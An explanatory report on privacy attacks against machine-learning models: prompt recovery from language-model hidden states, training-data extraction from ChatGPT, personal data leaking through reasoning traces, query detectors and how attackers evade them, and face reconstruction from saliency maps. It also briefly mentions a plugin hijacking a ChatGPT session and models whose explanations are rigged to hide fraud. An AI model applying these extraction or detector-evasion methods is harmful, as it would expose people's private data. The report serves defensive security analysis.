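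### Do a model's internal states identify its input?

A language model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes at each token, contain much more information than their average. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in a standard language model, which reads from left to right, two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token.

Take two different prompts s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the hidden state at the last token of s in a model with parameters θ. The squared distance between the two states is

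h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The model is a chain of very smooth operations, so h is a real-analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters that has no volume, much as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The function h isn't zero everywhere, because for any two prompts one can construct parameters that separate them. Developers start training from random parameters, which have zero probability of falling in the set where h is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot map a region with volume into a set without volume, so training does not undo the result. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, the result holds for all of them at once.

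The proof does not establish how far apart the states are, so two states could in principle be too close for a computer to distinguish. The researchers therefore compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no matches. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs of the resulting states per model. The distances remained far above their threshold for a match.

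The researchers also turned the result into an attack called SIPIT. The hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so an attacker who has the states for every position and can run the model can recover the prompt one token at a time. The attacker tries different first tokens until one reproduces the first state, then does the same for the second token, and so on. The model's gradients suggest which tokens to try first. On two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, SIPIT recovered 50 ten-token prompts without an error, even though the researchers had rounded the models' parameters to four bits each. It tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, or around 60 of the 32,000 tokens in the smaller model's vocabulary.

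Słowikowski and Majewski used a different attack on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. They adjust a list of numbers until it produces the right hidden state, then look for the nearest real token. With their standard settings, they recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Doubling the number of steps and checking up to 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5%. SIPIT was at least 27 times faster and made no errors on the same kind of text. Most of the slower method's errors were in common function words, and it recovered content words almost perfectly. Its errors are also easy to locate, because when the attacker runs the recovered text through the model, a single wrong token increases the mismatch with the stolen states by many orders of magnitude. Someone who reconstructs a face from a classifier has no comparable way to check the result against the original.

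These attacks require the hidden states at every position, which ordinary chatbot users cannot access. An attacker might obtain them from a leaked cache, or by intercepting the traffic when a phone runs the first part of a model and a server runs the rest. The proof implies that the last state alone is enough to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for doing so to future work. The proof does not extend to recovering a prompt from the model's reply, since many prompts can lead to the same reply, such as "yes". Within those limits, the result is strong evidence that hidden states do not protect privacy just because people cannot read them, since anyone who can run the model can turn them back into text. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that organisations that store hidden states should have the same data-protection duties as if they stored the prompts.

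### Training text, and what counts as inversion

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so an attacker can recover training text without a decoder by prompting the model and reading the replies. It is hard to tell a memorised passage from a plausible invention. Wang and Luan cite work by Carlini and colleagues in 2021 that treats this as a membership inference problem. The attacker generates many passages, then tests which of them were in the training data. A successful attack can return an exact training record, whereas inverting an image classifier usually gives only a likeness.

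Authors disagree about which of these attacks to call model inversion. Nikolaou and colleagues use the term for recovering a prompt. Kreuer and colleagues apply it to embeddings, since the attacker rebuilds an input from what the model returned. Wang and Luan list training-data extraction separately from inversion, though they put both in the same family of attacks. In *Model inversion and membership inference*, the law firm Hogan Lovells describes how the New York Times got ChatGPT to return text very similar or identical to its articles, and calls the queries "similar to model inversion". If inversion means reconstructing private data from a model or its outputs, all of these attacks qualify.

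How model inversion is defined affects the advice developers get. An early version of the AI security guide from OWASP, a software security non-profit, told users of generative models to ignore model inversion and rated the risk as "low to zero". The current version, OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, drops that advice and tells anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model on sensitive data to consider inversion, although it still describes the risk for generative AI as "typically low to zero". By contrast, *Input Extraction*, part of a guide from the US research organisation RAND, treats "model inversion" as another name for input extraction and rates its consequences as moderate to high.

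Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of inversion. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* defines it as reconstructing training data by adjusting an input to maximize the model's confidence, which is how attackers invert classifiers. RAND uses the term for recovering what users type or upload, and treats extracting training data as a separate attack. OWASP also covers leaked prompts and training text in replies, but under other names, and warns that generative models make both more of a concern. A developer who read only OWASP's definition of inversion could easily miss these risks.

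OWASP also lists embedding inversion as a separate threat and states that it needs only read access to the stored embeddings. Read access is enough to steal the embeddings, but the attacker needs the embedding model as well to train a decoder. OWASP warns that deleting a document does not automatically delete its embedding. If the bank erased a customer's letter but not its embedding, an attacker might still recover some of the text.

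### Personal data in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People often read this *reasoning trace* as an explanation of the answer, so a service that shows it to users is releasing an explanation. The trace may not reflect how the model arrived at the answer, but showing it still exposes any personal data it contains. The model copies this data from the prompt, so the attacker doesn't have to reconstruct anything, and the leak isn't strictly inversion.

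Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, gave models the profiles of 20 invented people, each with 26 items such as age and health conditions. In each test, the model acted as a personal assistant, for example booking a restaurant table, and had to decide whether to share one item. It had instructions to use placeholders instead of personal data in its reasoning. Across eight reasoning models, between 19% and 78% of the reasoning traces contained personal data anyway. DeepSeek-R1 followed the instruction most often, but used a placeholder in only about 5% of its traces. A model might correctly refuse to reveal someone's age after writing it in its reasoning.

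Hiding the reasoning trace only partly protects the data. On average, 5.6% of the answers contained some of the reasoning, because the model kept reasoning after it was supposed to stop. Green and colleagues also instructed the model in the prompt to repeat its reasoning. In 24.7% of cases, this revealed at least one private item that a similar attack on the prompt itself had not. The profile was already in the prompt, so the trace gave the attacker a second way to reach the same data.

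When three models were made to reason for a fixed number of tokens, raising that number from 175 to 1,050 increased the share of traces with personal data by about 12 percentage points, but made the answers about 10 points better at withholding what they should. Shorter reasoning would therefore be safer if outsiders can read the trace, and longer reasoning if they see only the answer. Switching the reasoning off made the models about 11 points worse at sharing the items they were supposed to share. It also didn't always work, because a model would sometimes start reasoning again and reveal the data. Replacing the personal data in the trace with placeholders before the model answered improved the privacy of the answers by about 3 points but made them about 8 points less useful.

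Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *Safer Reasoning Traces*. They put invented personal details into prompts for six models and counted how often the details reappeared in the reasoning or the answer. This happened in 52.3% of cases with a plain question and in 86.3% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. For social security numbers, the rate with Meta's Llama 3.3 rose from 4% to 100%. But the step-by-step prompt also told the model to recall the item and state it in a final answer, so those instructions may account for some of the 34-point difference. The models were also repeating the user's own details back to the user, which becomes a breach only if somebody else can read the conversation or its logs.

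In a further test, Ahrend and colleagues varied the limit on reasoning between 0 and 1,035 tokens. Most models leaked more when allowed to reason at all, but raising the limit further made little difference. The exception was OpenAI's o3, whose leakage rose from almost nothing at 138 tokens to 53% at 1,035, partly because the lower limits cut its responses short.

They also tried filters that check the text for personal data before anyone sees it. The best filter differed from model to model. One that used Anthropic's Claude Opus as a judge scored above 0.99 out of 1 on the output of Llama 3.3 and Mixtral, but only 0.256 on DeepSeek-R1's. DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning may have rephrased the details in ways the filter missed.

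## Does an opaque model hide an attack from its owner?

When a filter misses personal data in a language model's written reasoning, staff can still find it by reading the text. A loan model produces no such text. It may use millions of parameters, none of which means anything on its own, to turn an application into a score, so the bank's staff see only the application and the score.

The strongest argument that opacity helps attackers is that a bank whose staff understood its model would be better able to anticipate, detect and trace an attack. On this view, a bank with an opaque model cannot tell what the model has memorised, so it doesn't know what an attacker could steal. During an attack, staff cannot explain any of the model's decisions, so an answer that helps the attacker looks like any other. If a borrower's income later appears on the internet, nobody can establish whether it came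 from the model.

### Who makes the argument

Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), who work at Germany's federal office for information security (BSI), argue in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that nobody can translate the inner workings of a deep neural network into terms a person can follow. They call this very dangerous for security because "attacks can essentially only be detected from incorrect behaviour of the model". They add that this behaviour may also be hard to notice.

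Berghoff and colleagues mainly consider two other attacks, both of which make a model give wrong answers. In a poisoning attack, somebody tampers with the training data, for example so that a traffic-sign recogniser reads a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. The recogniser still passes its ordinary tests, and nobody can find the flaw by looking at the parameters. The other attack uses *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. Berghoff and colleagues leave data theft largely out of scope, though they mention that an attack might uncover the training data of a medical model.

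The points about memorised data and tracing a leak both appear in an opinion paper from the advisory group of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI*, Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) ask for extra attention to people's rights over their data, because the data in an AI system is often not explicitly visible. They also warn that a lack of explainability "may affect an organisation's ability to investigate and mitigate" the effects of a compromise, and they consider explainable systems easier to debug, monitor and audit. The paper does not bind ENISA. They ask the agency to work out how explainability and cybersecurity are related, so they seem to consider the question open.

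ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) states that explainability can "support forensics and analysis of decisions", but it also gives a reason to doubt that this applies to inversion. It classes inversion as an "oracle" attack, in which the attacker sends carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs, and lists seven weaknesses that make such attacks possible. These include poor management of access rights and outputs that reveal too much about the model, but not lack of explainability, which the report links only to failures and malfunctions of the application.

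ENISA's recommended defenses against oracle attacks include shorter outputs and differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a model releases. ENISA also warns that building explainable models can conflict with security, because decisions that are easier to understand can make adversarial examples easier to construct.

In an International Monetary Fund blog post, *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) argues that opaque models make it harder for financial authorities to detect emerging risks. Adrian is concerned with trading systems that all react to the same signal, not with attacks on models.

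The official bodies make a general case about opacity. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, applies it to model inversion, stating that without explainability "it becomes difficult to detect and prevent such attacks". The company offers no experiment or incident in support. It recommends LIME, SHAP and other tools that show which inputs influence a decision, but doesn't explain how this information would expose an attacker.

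### Finding out what a model has memorised

Readable models do have an advantage here, because their owners can inspect what they store. The decision trees that Fredrikson and colleagues attacked on BigML recorded how many people had followed each path. Before sharing such a tree, an owner could have read through it and removed the paths that only one or two people had taken. The clearest example is the nearest-neighbour method, which ENISA classes as fully explainable. It labels a new record by comparing it with stored ones, and its owner knows exactly what it has memorised because it keeps every training record whole.

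The owner of an opaque model can measure how much it reveals about its training data, even though they can't tell by inspecting it. Because they hold both the training data and the parameters, they can run known inversion attacks on the model and compare the results with the real records, which no outsider can do. They can also test how much worse the model does on a record when that record is left out of training, as Wen and colleagues did with their face recognisers.

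Owners of language models can test for memorisation by planting false secrets in the training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) planted secrets such as random numbers, then checked whether the trained model gave these higher probabilities than similar numbers that were not in the data. A large gap means that the model has memorised the planted number and has probably memorised some real secrets too. The test needs only the model's probabilities, so it works just as well on an opaque model.

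Inspecting the model's internals can supplement these tests. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found that image classifiers store memorised examples mostly in a small number of neurons spread across several layers. They then devised a training method that steers memorised examples into neurons chosen in advance. When they switched those neurons off, accuracy on the memorised examples fell from 100% to 3%. An owner could use such a method to find and remove private details, although the researchers measured classification and did not try to invert the models.

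Each behavioural test shows only what a particular attack or measurement can find, and a better attack may find more. Leaving out records one at a time also takes a lot of computation for a large model, because each test means training it again. So opacity makes it harder to know what a model has memorised, but the owner can still get a partial answer.

### What staff would see during an attack

Model inversion need not cause the incorrect behaviour that Berghoff and colleagues expect to reveal an attack. The attacker doesn't change the model, and every answer can be what the model should return.

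Suppose that an attacker wants the income of a past borrower, an electrician who had £6,000 of debts and one missed payment and who got the loan. The attacker enters these details into the bank's web form again and again, changing only the income. With invented numbers, the bank's log might look like this:

| Query | Job | Debts | Missed payments | Stated income | Approval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
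| 1 | Electrician | £6,000 | 1 | £30,000 | 0.41 |
| 2 | Electrician | £6,000 | 1 | £32,000 | 0.42 |
| 3 | Electrician | £6,000 | 1 | £34,000 | 0.91 |
| 4 | Electrician | £6,000 | 1 | £36,000 | 0.44 |
| 5 | Electrician | £6,000 | 1 | £38,000 | 0.45 |

The score jumps at £34,000 because the model has memorised a real borrower with those details. An analyst who reviewed the decisions one at a time would have little reason to question any of them. But anyone who sorted the log by job and debts would see five applications that differ only in income, and the jump in score, without needing an explanation of the model.

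An explanation might help with the next question, which is why the score jumps. Perhaps the bank offers a cheaper loan to people who earn between £33,000 and £35,000, in which case the jump is harmless. If staff can see that no such rule exists, they have good reason to suspect that the model has memorised somebody. There is a simpler check, though. The bank has its old loan files and can look for a borrower who matches the probe. (A match doesn't prove an attack, since past borrowers do apply again.)

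Now suppose the bank used a scorecard whose points staff could add up by hand. They could confirm that every score was right, but this would not help them recognize that the applicant was an attacker. The relation between the queries reveals the attacker, and an explanation of a single decision leaves that relation out.

### Detecting suspicious queries

Several research groups have built detectors that look for relations between queries. The best known is PRADA, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2019) designed against model extraction. For each customer, PRADA measures the distance between every new query and the nearest earlier one that received the same label. The distances between ordinary inputs roughly follow a bell curve. Extraction attacks at the time made many of their queries by changing earlier ones by a fixed amount, so the distances clustered around a few values. PRADA raises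 an alarm when the distances fit a bell curve too poorly. In tests on models that classified handwritten digits and traffic signs, it detected all the extraction attacks then known, with no false alarms.

That perfect score depended on attackers not knowing about the detector. An attacker can add harmless queries until the distances look normal again, spread the queries over several accounts, or avoid artificial inputs altogether. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2020), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, found that an attacker with more realistic resources than earlier studies had assumed could copy complex image classifiers and evade the known defences.

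Another detector, Blacklight (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022), detects people searching for adversarial examples by trial and error, which involves sending long runs of almost identical images. It stores a compact fingerprint of each image and flags any new image whose fingerprint overlaps too much with an earlier one. It compares images across accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. Blacklight detected all eight attacks in its tests, often after a handful of queries.

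Here too, a better-informed attacker did much better. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) first send some queries to learn how similar two images can be before the detector flags them, then make the remaining queries just different enough to avoid detection. Against Blacklight and similar detectors, this raised the success rate of existing attacks from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

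None of these figures is a detection rate for inversion, but some inversion attacks should look to a detector much like the attacks the figures cover. An attacker who estimates gradients by changing one number at a time sends many nearly identical faces, which is the pattern Blacklight is designed to detect. An attacker who trains a decoder, as in Inv-Alignment, instead sends a large set of unrelated photographs, each once, so a detector based on similarity probably couldn't distinguish that attacker from a customer who makes many queries.

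PRADA uses only the queries and their labels, and Blacklight uses only the queries. A bank could put either in front of a simple scorecard or a deep network. This is a serious problem for the claim that opacity hides attacks as they happen, since the tools with the best measured results don't depend on explanations of the model's answers.

There is some evidence that explanations can help flag hostile inputs. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2020) computed Shapley values for the internal signals of image classifiers and trained a second network to recognise the values that adversarial examples produce. This network detected adversarial examples with high accuracy, including those made by methods it was not trained on. Presumably this works because a model that labels an image of a dog as a cat does so for unusual reasons. The method may do worse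 against inversion, particularly towards the end of a search, because a good reconstruction of a face gets the right label for the usual reasons.

The classifiers in that experiment were ordinary opaque networks, so an owner could use the method without switching to a readable model.

### Attacks that leave little in the log

Query monitoring has a gap that explanations can't fill either, because many inversion attacks send few queries or none:

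| Attack | Queries to the owner's service | What the log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring one hidden attribute | A handful per person | Almost nothing, unless the attacker repeats it for many people |
| Searching for a face using scores | Hundreds of thousands | Long runs of very similar images |
| Searching for a face using labels only | Tens of thousands | Groups of similar images |
| Training a decoder on the scores | One per auxiliary photograph | Many unrelated, ordinary photographs |
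| Inverting a copy of the model on the attacker's machine | None | Nothing |
| Decoding a stolen embedding or decision letter | None at the time | At most, earlier queries sent for practice |

Attacks on individual attributes are perhaps the hardest to notice. PRADA couldn't detect the survey attacks by Fredrikson and colleagues, which needed only two or four queries per person, because four distances between queries are too few to show whether they follow a bell curve. Limiting the number of queries wouldn't stop such an attack either.

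Attackers with white-box access leave no queries for the bank to inspect. Any branch or partner firm that receives the model can run an inversion on its own computers, and so can a thief who copies the parameters or an employee who is allowed to see them. The bank may notice the theft through its ordinary security systems, but it cannot observe what happens afterwards, and making the model easier to understand would not change that.

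An attack on a stolen decision letter also doesn't involve the bank's service. A bank that releases no reasons for its decisions avoids this particular leak, whether or not its staff understand the model.

### Tracing a leak afterwards

Suppose the electrician's income appears on the internet. The bank has to find out whether it came from the model, since it might instead have come from a stolen database or the electrician's own email. If it did come from the model, the bank also needs to know who extracted it.

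Investigators can answer the second question only from records of the model's use. To search for probes like the five above, they need the account, time, full input and full answer for each query. ENISA tells organisations to collect suitable logs for their machine-learning applications and to set up rules that detect attacks on them. Such a log is sensitive because it contains every applicant's form, and a careless bank could leak more data through it than through the model.

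Understanding the model does help investigators judge whether it could have been the source. If the model is a scorecard with six published weights, staff can quickly rule out that it stored one electrician's income, but not that somebody inferred the income from general relationships in the data, as the attack on the warfarin model mostly did. With a deep network, investigators would have to run their own attacks to see whether they could recover the figure. That takes longer, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model wasn't the source. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues are therefore right that a lack of explainability can hamper an investigation, but an owner would be better off with an opaque model and a good log than with a readable model and no log.

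The British government's list of weaknesses has a similar emphasis. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), an assessment by Manchester Metropolitan University and the accountants Grant Thornton, covers 32 vulnerabilities from design to maintenance. Two concern poor logging, which the assessment links to slower detection and unnoticed weaknesses. The list has no entry for lack of explainability. The researchers compiled it from existing literature and interviews, so the omission reflects what others had thought worth naming and doesn't prove that opacity is harmless.

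### Can owners rely on explanations?

An owner who wants to use explanations for security also has to consider whether they are accurate. Most explanations of opaque models are *post hoc*, meaning a separate method calculates them for a model that was not built to be understood. The BSI's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) accepts that these methods are useful for research and for improving models, but doubts that they are secure and reliable enough for assessing AI products or protecting consumers.

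According to *BSI white paper on the explainability of artificial intelligence published*, a notice from the German technology association Silicon Saxony, the problems with explanations include disagreement between them and the ease of manipulating them. Two methods can give different reasons for the same decision. One tool might show the bank's analyst debts as the main factor against an applicant, while another shows the missed payment. If an alarm depends on unusual reasons, whether it goes off may therefore depend on which tool the bank has installed.

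Manipulation of explanations is the greater concern when someone has a motive to deceive. *A View on Vulnerabilites* (Pachl, Langer and colleagues) reviews more than 70 publications on the security of explanations. In some attacks, a small change to the input changes the explanation but not the prediction. One example in the review is a CT scan on which the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves, which could lead a radiologist to biopsy the wrong place.

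Other attacks alter the model itself. An attacker could change a fraud detector's parameters so that it passes fraudulent transactions and the LIME or SHAP explanations for those decisions look innocent. An analyst who trusted the explanations would be less likely to notice the fraud than one who had no explanations. Some researchers have built models whose explanations are false only when the input contains a secret pattern.

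Most of these attacks require knowledge of the model's design, its parameters and the explanation method. An outsider who can only use the bank's web form would usually lack this knowledge. Pachl and colleagues consider developers and malicious insiders more likely attackers. Such people are an inversion threat in any case, because they can copy the model and attack it in private.

The BSI's doubts therefore matter more for some owners than others. A bank that trained its own model has little reason to deceive itself, and can use explanations as one clue among several. But a bank that bought its model from a supplier is more like an outside inspector. If the model has memorised other people's data, the supplier may prefer that the bank not find out, so a tool from the same supplier would be poor evidence that it hasn't.

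Using a simpler model avoids some of these problems. Berghoff and colleagues recommend the least complex model that solves a task well enough. They cite studies in which decision trees and rule lists did better than complex models on most tasks with tabular data, for instance in health care and finance. A bank may therefore lose little or no accuracy by using a model its staff can read. They accept that simple models can't compete on images or speech, so a company that uses face recognition doesn't have this option.

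### Recorded attacks on real systems

If opacity lets inversion attacks go unnoticed, there might be records of attacks that were discovered late. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's assessment lists 22 attacks linked to weaknesses in AI systems (the summary gives the number as 23), and none is an inversion attack. Many are attempts to evade malware or spam detectors or to fool face-recognition systems. Others involve poisoned models, copied models and ordinary software flaws.

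In several of the cases, private data could be taken directly, which is easier than reconstructing an approximation of it from a model. A misconfigured code repository at the facial-recognition company Clearview AI let anyone create an account, which exposed the keys to storage containing 70,000 video samples. In another case, a malicious website could take over a ChatGPT session through a plugin and steal the conversation. A malicious software package that passed for part of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, exposed confidential data from the computers that installed it.

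In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) attacked a deployed system, ChatGPT, by asking it to repeat a single word forever. After a while, it sometimes stopped and produced passages from its training data. About $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct passages, some with personal details. This counts as inversion only in the broad sense that includes extracting training text. The owner could detect this attack from the output without understanding the network, because a chatbot that repeats one word hundreds of times and then prints a stranger's contact details is plainly malfunctioning.

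The lack of recorded inversions by criminals may mean that such attacks are rare because there are easier ways to steal data. It may also mean that the attacks happen unnoticed, as would be expected if opaque models hide them from their owners. A list of known incidents isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. According to the assessment, real cases are scarce, and many of those it includes are demonstrations by security teams.

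Their interviews suggest that organisations were making little effort to detect such attacks. Seven of the 17 organisations they invited took part, and only one, a large international bank, had deployed its own AI system. The bank's list of AI risks included the "black box" effect and model inversion as separate items. It assumed that its existing data-loss prevention systems would flag a serious breach, but it had not tested this. Such systems typically look for sensitive files or account numbers leaving the network. In an inversion attack, only ordinary scores leave the network, and the private data first appears on the attacker's computer. None of the companies interviewed had a response plan for security incidents affecting AI systems.

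No study appears to compare how often owners detect inversion attacks on opaque and readable models. A fair experiment would use the same private data, attacks and query logs for both kinds of model, and count how many attacks the staff caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. It should also test one opaque model twice, giving some analysts only the log and others the log and an explanation of each decision. This second comparison would be more useful to most owners, since adding internal explanations to an existing model is much easier than replacing it.

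## Do heatmap explanations help an attacker rebuild an image?

A model owner who generates an explanation for every decision, even if only for its own analysts, creates a new set of files to protect. Suppose a haulage company uses cameras and a model to rate how alert its drivers look. It deletes each photograph within seconds but keeps the model's score and a saliency map, which the driver can use to dispute a bad rating. Someone who stole these files would get the scores and maps but no photographs.

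*Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to use explanations for model inversion. It tested whether an attacker could use them to rebuild faces. In its scenario, a user sends a private photograph to a model, which returns a score for each label and a saliency map. The attacker obtains both, perhaps by breaking into storage, intercepting traffic, or finding them on social media where the user posted them. The attacker can also query the model and has a set of auxiliary photographs, but does not have the model's parameters.

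The photograph is a query record, so the model may never have trained on it. In the main experiment, the labels are emotions and the attacker wants to know who the person is, which is something the service never tried to find out. (Many tools draw the heatmap on top of the photograph. Anyone who steals one of those already has the photograph, so the attack matters only where the map is stored or sent separately.)

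### From scores to a picture

The attack trains a decoder on the auxiliary photographs, as Inv-Alignment does, except that the decoder receives the service's saliency map as well as its scores. Training minimises

L = Σ (A(f(x), e(x)) − x)²

Here x is an auxiliary photograph, f(x) the model's scores for it, e(x) the saliency map and A the attack network. The sum runs over all the photographs and their pixels. Once the network is trained, the attacker feeds it the stolen scores and map.

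The baseline attack does not use the heatmap. It uses a transposed convolutional network, which Yang and colleagues applied to inversion in 2019. An ordinary convolutional network shrinks an image step by step into a short list of numbers, and a transposed one does the reverse. For the emotion model, the transposed network expands six scores into a 4 × 4 grid, then doubles the grid's sides five times to reach 128 × 128 pixels.

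Six scores that add up to one contain too little information to describe a face. Many smiling faces produce nearly the same scores, and a network that minimises squared error does best by returning the average of all the faces that fit those scores. So the baseline's pictures are poor and look similar for different people.

A saliency map contains far more numbers. The Grad-CAM maps in this experiment had 16 × 16 = 256, and the gradient maps had one for each of the 16,384 pixels. The numbers also have positions, since the top left of the map concerns the top left of the photograph. Zhao and colleagues tried four ways of feeding the map to the attack network:

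- **Flatten** writes the map out as one long list and adds it to the scores. The network no longer has any direct indication of which numbers were neighbours.
- **CNN** first runs the map through convolutional layers, which pick out patterns but squeeze them into 64 numbers.
- **U-Net** does the same, but also has bypass connections. These copy each intermediate grid straight to the layer of the same size in the half of the network that draws the picture. An edge along the jaw can therefore reach the same place in the picture without passing through the 64 numbers.
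- **Flatten + U-Net** combines the first and third methods.

All four did better than the baseline, and each did better than the one listed before it. The same map therefore helped an attacker more when the attacker's network preserved the map's layout.

### Measuring the likeness

Attack accuracy shows whether a classifier assigns a reconstruction to the right person, but not how closely it resembles the original photograph. For that, researchers often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, a and b:

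SSIM(a, b) = [(2μ_a μ_b + C₁)(2σ_ab + C₂)] / [(μ_a² + μ_b² + C₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + C₂)]

In this formula, μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is the variance of its brightness, and σ_ab is the covariance, which is high when the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by numbers close to zero. For brightness values from 0 to 255, they are about 6.5 and 58.5. The final score is the average over all patches, and identical images score 1.

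Suppose a patch around an eye has an average brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 40. A blurred reconstruction has the same average and pattern, but a standard deviation of only 10. The covariance is then 400, and the score is (800 + 58.5) / (1,600 + 100 + 58.5) = 0.49. A uniform grey patch with the right average brightness would score 0.04, but two patches of plain black background would score 1.

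The last case is a problem for the emotion experiment, because its photographs have a black mask around the face that any competent attack network will reproduce. Zhao and colleagues plot the SSIM of their map-based attacks on this task between roughly 0.80 and 0.90. These scores partly reflect the mask, so they don't mean that the attacks copied the faces almost perfectly. Oksuz and colleagues warn more generally that high SSIM may come from background unrelated to the private information. They recommend reporting SSIM together with a measure of what the attacker wanted, such as the person's identity.

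Zhao and colleagues report several measures. One is 1 minus the mean squared error, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Another is attack accuracy, for which they trained a separate classifier on all the original photographs. They also compare the lists of numbers that this classifier computes just before it chooses a label, z for the original and z_r for the reconstruction. The similarity is exp(−‖z − z_r‖²). A reconstruction with a garbled chin but recognisable eyes could score well on this measure and badly on SSIM.

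*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* found that the classifiers used to score inversions often accept pictures that people reject. This is probably less of a problem here, because the attack network is trained only to match pixels, so its training doesn't reward patterns that fool a classifier.

### How much the map added

Zhao and colleagues used three main sets of images in their experiments. iCV-MEFED contains 24,120 laboratory photographs of about 115 people showing six emotions. The subset they took from CelebA contains 30,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities. MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits. The researchers trained the target model on half of each set and gave the other half to the attacker, who used 80% of it to train the attack networks and the rest to test them.

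Adding a single heatmap raised attack accuracy by a factor of up to 33 on the emotion task and up to 2.4 on CelebA, where the model had to identify the person.

The multiples for the emotion task are large mainly because the baseline was low. The paper shows the accuracies only in charts, but the multiples put limits on them. The largest gain on this task, with a richer set of maps, was 42-fold. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the baseline must have been below 2.4%, while guessing among 115 people is right 0.9% of the time. If the baseline was at least as good as guessing, a 33-fold gain means the attack with one map identified between 29% and 79% of the people, which is a serious leak for a service that only rates emotions.

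Attack accuracy on CelebA is best interpreted differently, as a measure of picture quality. The labels there are people, so a thief who steals the scores can usually identify the person without reconstructing anything. The map also gives the thief the picture itself, including details such as a hat or an expression.

Richer explanations leaked more. Grad-CAM can produce a separate map for each label, which helps a user who wants to know why the model chose "tired" over "alert". With maps for all six emotions, the gain rose from 33-fold to 39-fold. The 42-fold gain came from the components of a single Grad-CAM map. Grad-CAM computes its map for a label c as

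E = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

where each A_k is an activation map, the output of one filter in the network's last convolutional layer. The weight α_k is the average effect of that activation map on the score for c, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The emotion model has 512 filters in that layer, so a service that released the components would give out about 131,000 numbers for a photograph of 16,384 pixels. Zhao and colleagues think that developers would use such maps for debugging and are unlikely to show them to customers, but they warn that an attacker may find them if the service does not restrict access.

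### Which maps leak most?

Zhao and colleagues compared four types of map: the gradient, Grad-CAM, *gradient times input* and *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). Gradient times input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's brightness. LRP starts with the model's score and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. From least to most useful for the attacker, the maps were LRP, the gradient, Grad-CAM and gradient times input. This order was the same for every way of feeding the map to the attack network.

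Gradient times input leaks most because it multiplies the photograph itself by the gradient. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and a gradient of 0.5, the map shows 0.4 there. The attacker doesn't know the gradient, but can learn from the auxiliary photographs what gradients usually look like, and black pixels are always exactly zero in the map. If a service released both the gradient and gradient times input, an attacker could recover the photograph by dividing the second by the first, except where the gradient is zero.

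Grad-CAM also contains a version of the photograph, since it adds together activation maps that are filtered copies of it, but the addition blurs the details. A plain gradient map depends on the photograph less directly, because it contains no filtered copy and reflects the image only through the network's gradients, which vary from one image to another.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2022) repeated the attack to test a defence, and report the absolute figures in *Learning to Generate Inversion-Resistant Model Explanations*. They used the same kinds of small target network and averaged five runs. The table shows attack accuracy without the defence, with SSIM in brackets. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet-100 contains larger photographs in 100 categories.

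| Images | Guessing | Scores only | Scores + gradient | Scores + Grad-CAM | Scores + LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.1% | 2.2% (0.44) | 10.0% (0.65) | 11.0% (0.58) | 21.5% (0.82) |
| ImageNet-100 | 1% | 3.7% (0.34) | 12.4% (0.39) | 6.2% (0.35) | 26.9% (0.65) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 29.7% (0.17) | 37.7% (0.29) | 39.5% (0.33) | 66.5% (0.89) |
| MNIST | 10% | 97.5% (0.55) | 98.5% (0.91) | 98.7% (0.96) | 98.7% (0.98) |

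Every type of map helped the attacker on every set of images, which supports the main finding. On CelebA, Grad-CAM multiplied accuracy by five, twice the gain in the original study, but only to 11%. Even with LRP, the classifier failed to recognise almost four in five of the reconstructed faces. Some of those failures may be due to the classifier itself, a small network trained on only about 15 photographs of each person.

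On MNIST, the heatmaps raised SSIM from 0.55 to more than 0.90 by revealing the shape of the person's handwriting. Accuracy is the wrong measure of this gain because the model's scores already identify the digit, so a network that draws a standard "7" whenever the model predicts "7" gets nearly perfect accuracy.

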